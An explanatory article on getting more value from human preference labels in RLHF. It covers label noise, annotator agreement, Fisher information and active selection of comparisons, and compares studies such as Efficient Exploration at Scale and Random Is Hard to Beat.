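# Getting more from preference labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback without extra human effort

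## How preference labels train a model, and where they lose value

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour instead of a reward written by a programmer. For language models, a person commonly reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of response people choose. RLHF is appealing because many goals are easier to recognise than to specify. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a household robot, for which nobody knows how to write a suitable reward function. They trace the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011, and list later uses in robot control, games and language models.

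Human judging is the costly part, and much of it is wasted. Annotators sometimes mark the wrong response. They also compare responses so alike that the choice is nearly random, or texts that the model in training would never write. A developer can pay for more judging. Implicit methods instead leave the annotator's job unchanged and make the labels more valuable by changing which responses are compared and how training uses the labels.

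Implicit methods use ordinary, deliberate labels. The term "implicit feedback" usually means something else: signals that people give without setting out to rate anything, such as clicks or facial expressions. Kaufmann and colleagues list it as a separate type of feedback.

### One comparison, from the screen to the policy

The MultiPref dataset contains about 10,000 comparisons. In each, four annotators judged two responses to the same prompt, rating one as significantly or slightly better or declaring a tie. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an example in which the prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response lists factors to weigh in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference.

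When an annotator picks the shorter of two responses, that recorded choice is the label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the datasets open to researchers typically contain the prompt, the responses and the label, but not whether the annotator was rushed or unsure. When several people judge the same pair, developers usually keep only the majority vote.

The labels go into a reward model, which gives each response a score meant to predict human preference. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model ties scores to labels by assuming that

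P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the difference inside the brackets is the margin. At a margin of 0, either response is equally likely to be preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of being preferred at a margin of 1, and an 88% chance at a margin of 2. So under the Bradley–Terry model, 12% of labels are expected to favor the lower-scoring response at a margin of 2, even if no labeler makes a mistake.

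For each comparison, training reduces the loss

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the response the label marks as better and y⁻ is the other one. The loss is small when the reward model already scores y⁺ far above y⁻. Every training step pushes the score of y⁺ up and the score of y⁻ down, with a force equal to the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite label. If the reward model scores both necklace answers equally, that force is 0.5. If it already favours the short answer by 2, the force is 0.12, since the label holds little news.

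The policy is the language model under training. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, π₀ is the reference model (normally the policy before this stage), and β > 0 sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) restates the known solution, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Because the reward model's errors enter the exponent, overrating a response by 1 when β = 0.5 multiplies its odds against a correctly scored rival by e², or about seven.

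Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It turns the same solution round, so that the reward of a response becomes β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts one reward from another, which leaves the loss

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))).

The quantity inside σ is the DPO reward gap, which measures how much more the policy favours y⁺ over y⁻ than the reference model does. Training on a label increases this gap just as it increases the reward model's margin, except that it directly changes the policy's probabilities.

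### What a flipped label does

Suppose the annotator prefers the short answer but clicks on the long one by mistake. The resulting label is flipped, meaning it marks the worse response as the better one. The loss is computed the same way as for a correct label, but with the two responses swapped in the formula, so the update lowers the short answer's score instead of raising it.

The flipped update is also larger than the correct one whenever the model already favours the better response. If a reward model favours that response by a margin of 2, a correct label pushes the margin up with force 0.12 and a flipped label pushes it down with force 0.88, so it takes about seven correct labels to cancel one flip. If one label in five is flipped, there are only four correct labels for each flip, and the margin shrinks. At that flip rate, for a pair on which every careful reader would agree, the pushes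 balance at a margin of log 4, about 1.4, however much better the preferred response is.

On average, that still leaves the better response with the higher score. But a large network can also memorise individual flipped labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes reward models that do this and lose the underlying pattern.

The standard mathematical treatment, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues adopt, describes label noise with a single number, the flip rate ε. It assumes that each judgment follows the Bradley–Terry model and is then recorded as its opposite with probability ε, which is less than one half. If the true margin is m, the recorded label favours the better response with probability (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m).

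### Near ties, repeats and outdated responses

Even an honest label provides little information when two responses are nearly tied, because one label is weak evidence of which is better. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) derives a lower bound on the number of labels needed to identify the better response. For a margin of 0.2 and an error chance of at most 10%, the bound is 65 independent labels on the same pair. At a margin of 2, a majority of three is enough. Near ties are common. Of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models, 31% were ties. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, in which some pairs average out to a tie after at least three people have judged them. The researchers leave those pairs out of reward-model training, so the judgments go unused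 there.

Votes can also split evenly because one response contains a serious error that few annotators have time to find. Xing models this with an attention multiplier, which scales down the true margin before it reaches the label, and shows that the information in a label falls with the square of the multiplier, so half the attention leaves a quarter of the information. Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the majority is right on every pair, but annotators see the gap between B and C far more clearly than the other gaps. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those votes ranks B above A, and collecting more votes of the same kind would not correct the error.

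Labels also lose value through repetition, even if each one is correct and the last takes an annotator as long as the first. A hundred clean labels on nearly tied pairs that all involve the same trade-off, such as length against completeness, give an estimate of the reward margin with a standard error of 0.2. A second hundred reduces the standard error to 0.14 but does not help the reward model recognise faulty code.

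Labels also go out of date. Developers usually sample the two responses from the model before preference training. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the DPO estimate is therefore not strictly the maximum-likelihood one, because that would require pairs sampled from the policy that training is meant to produce. As the policy changes, it writes responses unlike those people judged, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Public datasets widen the gap. The responses in HelpSteer3-Preference come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, some as small as Gemma 2B. Wang and colleagues criticize earlier datasets because their responses came from models that were weak by the standards of 2025.

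### How often people agree

Researchers can't observe the flip rate directly, but they can measure how often two people, or the same person asked twice, give the same label. If each label flips independently with probability ε = 0.2 and the better response is otherwise obvious, two labels agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

The latest figure for how often people agree with their own earlier labels comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Ten people repeated their judgments after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Among the comparisons where they had first called a response only "slightly better", they chose the same side in 17 of 29. The sample is tiny, but the result led the researchers to test their models only on the "much better" judgments.

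Experts do not agree with each other much more often. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports on 5,651 comparisons of long research reports, each labeled by three experts. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of comparisons. Agreement was highest in law and lowest in the arts. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, specialists in the relevant occupation spent over an hour on each comparison and agreed 71% of the time. Their judgments were used to grade models, not to train them. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement on 300 pairs. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found 56.0% agreement on which of two arguments is more persuasive.

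The 71.4% in the rubrics paper is a ceiling only for predicting one expert's label, though the paper treats it as a practical ceiling for any model trained on such labels. The majority label from several people is more stable than any one person's label. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while pairs of humans agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time.

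Published datasets can show much higher agreement than this, often because the annotations were filtered. The usual measure is Cohen's κ, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement; the weighted version penalises large disagreements more. Wang and colleagues report a weighted κ of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, but they computed it after keeping the three annotations per comparison that agreed best and dropping comparisons where even those three were far apart. Zhang and colleagues used annotations from before such filtering and found 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the HelpSteer series.

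Estimated label noise varies widely among early RLHF datasets for language models. HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic released in April 2022, relied on crowd workers under what Wang and colleagues call limited quality controls. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 38.97% of its labels are noisy. The same analysis gives 47.77% for SHP, a dataset built from online forums, and 3.58% for the first HelpSteer dataset, from 2023.

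Robot control allows a more direct check, because labels can be compared with a simulator's programmed reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) finds that human labels contradict that reward in 55% and 60% of comparisons in two datasets of a simulated robot hand. The paper calls this noise, but carelessness alone would produce at most 50% disagreement, so it seems likelier that the annotators were judging by something other than the programmed reward.

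The same doubt applies to the language-model figures, since much disagreement comes from taste or an unclear prompt rather than from mistakes. An agreement rate of 68% could therefore occur with a flip rate well below 0.2, or with one above 0.2 if annotators share their errors, for instance by all trusting the longer answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels record no stable preference. When they removed the least consistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. It is unclear what a correct label would be for such prompts, and a flip rate can't be defined without one.

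### What 1,000 labels are worth when one in five is flipped

With ε = 0.2, a set of 1,000 comparisons has 800 good labels and 200 bad ones. The set is worth fewer than 600 good labels, so even subtracting the bad labels from the good ones overstates its value.

Fisher information measures how useful a label is for estimating the true margin m. It depends on how much a small change in m shifts the probability of each label, relative to the random variation in the labels. When it is high, a few labels are enough to estimate m precisely. Information adds up over independent labels, and with many of them the variance of the best estimate is about one divided by the total information.

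If a label favours the better response with probability q, the information it provides about m is (dq/dm)² / [q(1 − q)].

1. For a clean label, q equals p = σ(m). Its rate of change is p(1 − p), so the information is p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when the responses are tied.
2. With flips, q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p. The rate of change shrinks to (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p), so the information is (1 − 2ε)² p²(1 − p)² / (q(1 − q)).
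3. Dividing the result of step 2 by that of step 1 gives the worth of one noisy label in clean labels at the same margin: (1 − 2ε)² · p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)).

When two responses are nearly tied, p and q are both close to one half and the last fraction is close to 1. The worth is then about 0.6² = 0.36, so the 1,000 labels carry as much information as about 360 clean ones. At a true margin of 2, p is 0.881 and q is 0.728, so the worth is 0.36 × 0.105 / 0.198 = 0.19, and the 1,000 labels carry as much information as about 190 clean ones.

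| True margin | Clean labels favouring the better response | The same with ε = 0.2 | Clean-label equivalent of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 360 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 307 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 191 |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 92 |

Flipped labels do more damage when one response is clearly better, because the size of a large margin is estimated from how rarely people choose the worse response. At a margin of 2, people choose it in 12% of clean labels. Flips raise this to 27%, and most of that 27% comes from the flips rather than the margin. It is still easy to tell which response is better, but harder to tell by how much.

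Near ties give the most information about the margin, even though they are the hardest pairs to rank. An estimate with a standard error of 0.2 is precise, but it still cannot reliably distinguish a margin of 0.1 from one of −0.1. Near ties are the most informative only if annotators pay full attention. If the responses look tied because annotators missed something, Xing's squared multiplier applies and the labels may carry almost no information.

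Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error of their noise-corrected version of DPO is at most of the order of (1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n), where d is the number of policy parameters and n the number of comparisons. The same factor of (1 − 2ε)² follows from this bound, because keeping it constant as ε rises from 0 takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, or about 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2. If we treat the noise estimates above as flip rates, 1,000 nearly tied labels are worth 862 clean ones at HelpSteer's 3.58% and 49 at HH-RLHF's 38.97%.

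All of this assumes that labels are flipped at random and that the developer knows the flip rate, ε. In practice, mistakes cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts, and the developer has to guess the flip rate. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation, which means trying several values on held-out data. The problem is older than RLHF. *Inference problems in binary regression model with misclassified responses* (2016) cites statistical work showing that ignoring such errors severely biases the estimates, and notes that the usual remedy is a subsample with both the true and the recorded answers. The figures of 360 and 190 are therefore best read as what a well-informed developer could get from the labels.

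### What implicit methods spend instead

The straightforward way to recover the lost labels is to ask more of people, which works but costs money. *HelpSteer2* (2024) put every annotation through at least two human reviews, and κ for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. HelpSteer3-Preference required three to five annotators per comparison, a written reason of 10 to 50 words from each, and a relevant degree for science questions. The first HelpSteer project put its annotators through a training course.

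A method is implicit if it requires no extra human effort, meaning that the annotator's task stays the same. Implicit methods can show people different comparisons, use a "slightly better" button that was already on the screen, or use response times that the software already logged. A method that requests second opinions is not implicit, however well an algorithm chooses the cases.

Most of these methods use extra computation instead of extra human effort, either to score a large pool of candidate comparisons before anyone labels them or to train a model several times. Some need a target set, a small collection of trusted comparisons that represents what the finished model should do well. People have to label that set, so a developer who doesn't already have one will need extra human effort to create it.

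Others use labels from another model. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models labelled comparisons, guided by human-verified examples. They matched the human label on 87% of uncontroversial pairs and 77% of potentially controversial ones. Labels made this way also carry the labelling model's biases. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which labelled several popular datasets, tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to write like it.

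## Choosing which comparisons people label

A developer can usually generate far more comparisons than people have time to label. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, and labelling some of those pairs would improve a reward model much more than labelling others. Active selection uses a fixed labelling budget on the pairs that look most informative, while the annotator still reads two responses and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, treats this as a sequential design problem, in which the answers collected so far guide the choice of the next comparison.

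One round goes like this:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model predicts the label for every pair of responses, with an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is.
3. A selection rule turns these estimates into a score for each pair.
4. People label the highest-scoring pairs.
5. The developer retrains the reward model on the enlarged dataset and, if training is online, updates the policy too.

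Discarding weak pairs after people have labelled them can improve training, but it doesn't save any labelling time. Active selection saves that time by filtering out weak pairs before people label them, if the estimates in step 2 are good.

### Uncertainty that a label can reduce

Two different situations can lead a reward model to predict a 50% chance that an annotator will prefer one response over another. Suppose one pair consists of two paraphrases of the same correct answer. Past labels show that people don't care which wording they get, so the prediction will stay at 50%. Another pair consists of two working programs, one faster and the other easier to read. Few past labels bear on that trade-off, so it is equally likely that 90% of annotators prefer the readable program or that only 10% do. The prediction is again 50%, the average of those two possibilities.

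A label on the paraphrases is a coin toss with a known coin. A label on the programs is evidence about what people want. Information gain measures the difference:

gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Here p is the chance that an annotator prefers a given response, and both averages are taken over the possibilities that the data leave open. The entropy H measures how unpredictable a label is, in bits, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 50%. For the paraphrases, both terms equal 1 bit, so the gain is 0. For the programs, the first term is also 1 bit because the label is just as unpredictable beforehand. But if we knew which possibility was true, the label would be fairly predictable, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is about 0.53 bits.

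Researchers call the uncertainty that more labels can remove epistemic, and the randomness that would remain aleatoric. After one label for the readable program, the probability that most annotators prefer it rises from 50% to 90%, and a second label on the same pair would add only 0.21 bits of information on average. The reward model therefore needs retraining between rounds, because scores computed before the first label would overstate the value of the second.

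Flipped labels also reduce the gain. If one label in five is flipped, the two possible probabilities for the programs change from 10% and 90% to 26% and 74%, and the gain falls from 0.53 to 0.17 bits.

Labels on near ties still carry the most Fisher information about the margin, but estimating it more precisely is of little use for the paraphrases, because past labels already show that their margin is close to zero.

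A single reward model produces one prediction per pair, which can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The usual remedy is to train an ensemble of several reward models on the same labels, starting from different random values. Their predictions are similar where the labels determine the prediction and vary elsewhere, so the variance of the predictions is the selection score. If half the models predict 10% for the readable program and half predict 90%, the variance is 0.16. If every model predicts 50% for the paraphrases, the variance is 0.

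Some methods instead average the entropy of each member's prediction. That scores the paraphrases 1 and the programs 0.47, so the annotator gets the paraphrases, which are already known to be a tie. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this rule concentrates labels on the comparisons whose answers are most random, which are also the hardest for people to judge.

However, disagreement is only a proxy for what the ensemble hasn't learned. If all its members were trained on labels from annotators who favored longer answers, they may agree and still be wrong. A rule that selects pairs by disagreement will then skip the pairs that could expose the mistake.

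### Covering many trade-offs

An ensemble scores each pair separately, so the labels for the fifty highest-scoring pairs in a batch may all depend on the same question. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) found that simple estimates of epistemic uncertainty select redundant comparisons. Its method, BAL-PM, adds a second term to the score to reward a varied set of prompts. On two human preference datasets, BAL-PM needed 33% to 68% fewer labels.

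D-optimal design, an older idea from statistics, deals with redundancy through the reward model's parameters. Describe each response by a list of numerical features, and let z be the difference between the two lists in a pair. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights θ, the margin is zᵀθ. Each label adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the Fisher information matrix M, which records how precisely the labels determine θ in every direction. D-optimal design selects the pair that most increases the determinant of M, and so most reduces the volume of the region in which θ plausibly lies. Adding one pair multiplies the determinant by

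1 + p(1 − p) · zᵀM⁻¹z.

The last factor is large when past comparisons provide little information about the features on which this pair differs. Suppose a developer has 100 labels on nearly tied pairs that differ by one unit in length, and four on nearly tied pairs that differ by one unit in correctness. Another length pair would multiply the determinant by 1.01, while another correctness pair would multiply it by 1.25. The rule therefore selects the correctness pair, even if the predicted preference is close to 50/50 for both pairs.

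Selection is limited to responses the policy has generated, and the policy may rarely generate a good one for a hard prompt. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same coverage measure before selection, while training the policy. It adds to the DPO objective a bonus that grows with √(zᵀV⁻¹z), where V serves the same purpose as M and z comes from the language model's internal representation of the responses. The bonus keeps the policy from ceasing to produce a kind of response after a few unfavourable labels.

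### Selecting close calls

D-optimal design is meant to estimate θ precisely. A developer may only need to know which response in each pair is better, and that takes less precision for some pairs than for others. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) use this difference to select pairs. They estimate each pair's margin, compute a confidence range around it, and score the pair by half the width of the range minus the absolute value of the estimated margin. The score is positive only if the range includes zero, meaning either response could still be better.

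| Invented pair | Estimated margin | Confidence range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner, few relevant labels | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Close call, some relevant labels | 0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Near tie, many relevant labels | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 |

Choosing the comparison with the widest range selects the clear winner, even though every value in that range favours the same response. Uncertainty sampling chooses the smallest estimated margin, so it selects the near tie, where little remains to learn. Zhao and Jun's rule selects the close call.

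They prove that the saving can be large in a simple case where d pairs have no features in common, so a label on one gives no information about the others. One pair has a small margin m, and the rest have a margin of 1. A rule based on width alone keeps labelling every pair until the hardest one is settled, which takes on the order of d/m² labels. Their rule drops each pair once its sign is clear and needs on the order of d + 1/m² labels. With 100 pairs and m = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

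Real comparisons share features, so the gap should be smaller in practice. Zhao and Jun tested the rule on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, with features from a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They trained only the final layer, which turns features into a reward. They added 50 labels at a time and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their rule predicted held-out labels more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up.

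They also used each reward model to choose the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. Their rule came out ahead at all three labelling budgets. Its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

Choosing pairs for their small margins without considering width can backfire. In a synthetic test with 100 pairs, Zhao and Jun included 40 hard pairs, all of which depended on one shared direction in feature space. Uncertainty sampling used its labels on the hard pairs and left many of the 60 easy pairs unsettled. It did much worse than every other method, including random selection.

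### When close calls bring noisier answers

Near-tie selection sends people the comparisons on which their answers are least reliable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 45% of honest labels will favour the worse response when the true margin is 0.2. Zhao and Jun's proofs allow for that randomness but assume that labels follow the model exactly, with no extra mistakes on difficult pairs. If annotators look less carefully when two long answers seem alike, Xing's attention multiplier applies and the label is worth less than the rule predicts.

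The HH-RLHF test doesn't show how much this matters because its labels were already in the dataset. They include the usual mistakes of crowd workers, but nobody had to label only close calls in one session. Doing so might tire people, and each comparison might take longer. If each label took twice as long, halving the number of labels would save no human time.

It is also unclear how much the policy benefits from correctly ranking responses with nearly equal rewards. Confusing two responses whose rewards differ by 0.05 does little harm, because with β = 0.5 in the training objective, an error of that size changes a response's odds by only about 10%. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy translates into a better language model.

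Robotics researchers encountered the problem of hard questions earlier. One popular rule, volume removal, selects the comparison whose answer would rule out the most candidate reward functions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) explains that this can lead a robot to show people two options that are equally good or equally bad. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposes using information gain instead. The first term in the formula is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the person's uncertainty when giving it. Subtracting the second favours comparisons that the robot can't predict but the person can answer with confidence, like the two programs above. The rule needs no separate penalty for difficulty, but it relies on a realistic model of when people find a comparison difficult, and a Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for length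 or fatigue.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) introduces two rules for selecting pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, on the grounds that these pairs give a good signal for fine-tuning. It reports results as good as or better than those of fixed selection methods with as little as one sixth of the annotated data. Zhao and Jun give seemingly opposite advice, but for a different goal. Close calls help a reward model learn the boundary between better and worse, while pairs with a large gap give the policy a clear example of what to imitate and what to avoid.

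### A tenfold saving with simulated annotators

Most reported reductions in labeling from active selection are by a modest factor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes ADPO, which requests a label only when the reward gap is poorly estimated and matched DPO with half the labels. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) reports accuracy instead of label savings. With 3,500 training comparisons and a reward model standing in for the annotator, uncertainty-based selection reached 63.5% accuracy on test comparisons, against 54.9% for standard RLHF.

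*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) claims a much larger gain. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with fewer than 20,000 labels and matched the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000.

The labels in the experiment came from a simulator rather than from people. The simulator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair, it computed a reward for each response, converted the two rewards into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and used that probability to pick the preferred response at random. The noise in the labels was therefore exactly the kind assumed in the theory. The same simulator evaluated the finished models on 1,000 new prompts by comparing their responses with those of the starting model, which had been through supervised fine-tuning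 but no RLHF.

The team compared four training methods. Each used every training prompt once, in batches of 64, with one label per prompt.

| Method | Model that writes the responses | Pair sent for labelling | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Random | No |
| Periodic | A model retrained after every 25,600 labels | Random | No |
| Online | The current model | Random two of sixteen | Yes |
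| Information-directed exploration | The current model | The two of sixteen with the most ensemble disagreement | Yes |

In the last method, the reward model has an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the main language model. Each member combines a fixed random network with a trainable one, and the whole ensemble adds well under 5% to the number of parameters. For every prompt, the policy generates 16 responses. The algorithm measures how much the members' predictions vary for each pair of responses and sends the pair with the highest variance to the simulator. It then uses the label to update the reward model and the ensemble.

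The selected pairs are easy to understand. For example, one prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

In the policy update that follows, the basic training signal for a response y compared with y′ is the predicted probability that y wins, minus one half. The algorithm processes each pair in both orders, so the two responses get signals that cancel, such as +0.3 and −0.3. It then adds the nudge, a small positive constant, to both signals, so training on balance raises the probability of what the policy has written. Without the nudge, the win rate of online training eventually collapsed. Stopping earlier or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave a weaker model.

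The online methods also get more training out of each label. The updated reward model ranks all sixteen responses, and the policy trains on the highest and lowest of them as well as on the labelled pair. The policy then trains on a new batch of prompts for which the algorithm requests no labels.

### How much of the gain comes from selection

The tenfold figure compares the complete algorithm with offline RLHF. Unlike offline RLHF, the complete algorithm uses responses from the current model, trains the policy with the nudge and extra updates, and chooses pairs with the ensemble, so the whole gain can't be credited to selection.

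The fair test of selection compares information-directed exploration with online training on random pairs. Apart from the ensemble, the two methods differ only in the shape of the reward model's final layers, and Asghari and colleagues report that the larger layers did not help the other methods. They conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided selection each bring very large gains, but they plot the comparison as curves and give a multiple only for the full algorithm against the offline baseline.

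Their other ablations concern online training. Removing the nudge led to the collapse described above. Removing the reward model and updating the policy directly from labels, as online DPO does, improved somewhat on offline RLHF but fell well short of the online method with a reward model. These tests show that much of the gain comes from the training procedure to which selection is added.

The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold gain, is extrapolated from curves fitted to each method's win rates. On those curves, a million labels with the team's algorithm give the same win rate as a billion with offline RLHF. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so the offline curve extends to 5,000 times that amount.

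A small change in the fit would change the result substantially. For the projection to hold, a fiftyfold increase in labels, from 20,000 to a million, must be worth a 5,000-fold increase in offline labels. That requires the offline equivalent to grow roughly as the number of labels to the power 2.2. With a power of 1.8, the same calculation gives a gain of about 230.

### A trial in which random selection held up

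In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection in online DPO and found almost no advantage over random selection. They trained four open models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from three 10,000-example samples, one each from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, its helpfulness part, and UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. In each setting, they gave both selection methods the same labelling budget and repeated the training with three random seeds.

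The active rule first keeps the prompts for which the policy's responses are least predictable (highest entropy). From the responses to those prompts, it then selects the pairs with the largest DPO reward gap.

Models again served as judges in place of people. They ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, through the stronger Skywork-Reward-V2 and the safety-focused Beaver-7B, to three sizes of GPT-5. Win rates are measured against the same model before preference training.

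| Task | Judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Harmlessness | Beaver-7B | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
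| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% | 61.5% |

Random selection had a higher average win rate than this form of active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy. With the GPT-5 judges, which were the best ones used, it was ahead in all six combinations, by 3 to 19 percentage points. In the UltraFeedback run judged by the full GPT-5, the model trained on actively selected comparisons did slightly worse than the model it started from.

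Several of active selection's wins involve failed runs. With Beaver-7B and Gemma-2B, random selection reduced accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9, which is what one collapsed run out of three would produce. Active selection left accuracy unchanged. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilise training where collapse is likely, but their UltraFeedback results give little support for this. With DeBERTa as judge, the Llama model lost 9.4 points under active selection and gained 1.1 under random selection. With Skywork as judge, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost many points under both methods.

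The collapses also show that a weak judge can give bad responses a high win rate. In one run, Gemma-2B gradually stopped producing text. By step 500 all sixteen sampled responses were empty, yet the judge, Beaver-7B, still rated them above the original model's responses more than 70% of the time.

Active selection was also slower. One cycle of selecting, labelling and updating took 181 seconds on a single GPU, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. This difference matters less if people supply the labels. The specialists in *GDPval* needed over an hour per comparison, so three extra minutes of computing would be worthwhile if it saved even one of their judgments, but active selection generally saved none in these experiments.

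Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection strategy and no model above 7 billion parameters. They also acknowledge that they left out methods that aim for diversity and had no data on coding or long reasoning.

### Why the two studies disagree

The results disagree partly because their baselines differ. Asghari and colleagues measure their tenfold gain against offline training, while Oh and colleagues train online in both arms of their study. Random selection in *Random Is Hard to Beat* therefore already benefits from fresh responses from the current model. Oh and colleagues think this is why random pairs are so hard to improve on.

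The selection rules probably explain more. An ensemble's variance is high where the reward model is uncertain about what people prefer. A large DPO reward gap means the policy already strongly favours one response. If the policy is right, a correct label adds little information, and a flipped label does far more harm than a correct one does good. Entropy is also a poor measure of uncertainty about preferences, since it can be high when a policy could write many equally good poems. Oh and colleagues also don't divide the entropy by response length, so selecting for high entropy would favour prompts that invite long answers.

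Melikidze and colleagues got good results from pairs with large gaps in predicted quality, so large gaps can't be the whole problem. But their pipeline predicts quality with uncertainty estimates, whereas the DPO reward gap is computed from the policy that the labels are meant to correct.

The rules also differ in whether they discard prompts. Asghari and colleagues label one pair for every prompt and select only among the responses, so the labelled data stay as varied as the prompts. The rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* discards some prompts, and BAL-PM's results suggest that selecting by uncertainty without a term for diversity leads to redundant data. Random selection keeps the data varied without any extra work.

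Methods also differ in how they use each label. With a separate reward model, one informative label changes the scores of many responses that nobody judged, and the policy can train on all of them. DPO applies the label only to the pair that was judged. Choosing informative comparisons would therefore help less in online DPO, which fits the finding by Asghari and colleagues that their own attempts without a reward model were not competitive.

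Scale and stability may also contribute. The Google DeepMind experiment used a slightly larger model and 200,000 varied prompts, and the nudge prevented the collapses that make several win rates in *Random Is Hard to Beat* erratic. Neither study tested the other's selection rule, so the evidence doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

Results were already mixed before either paper. Kaufmann and colleagues report that uncertainty-based rules usually beat random selection in control tasks, but random selection was competitive in some well-known experiments, including one from 2017 that helped establish RLHF. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), some of whom later worked on *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, found that the benefit depended on both the uncertainty estimate and the rule that used it. Their best method, double Thompson sampling,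 draws plausible reward functions at random from the ensemble and compares responses that score highest under different draws. Most labels therefore go to responses that might be the best available, and few go to ranking bad ones.

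## Filtering comparisons that are already labelled

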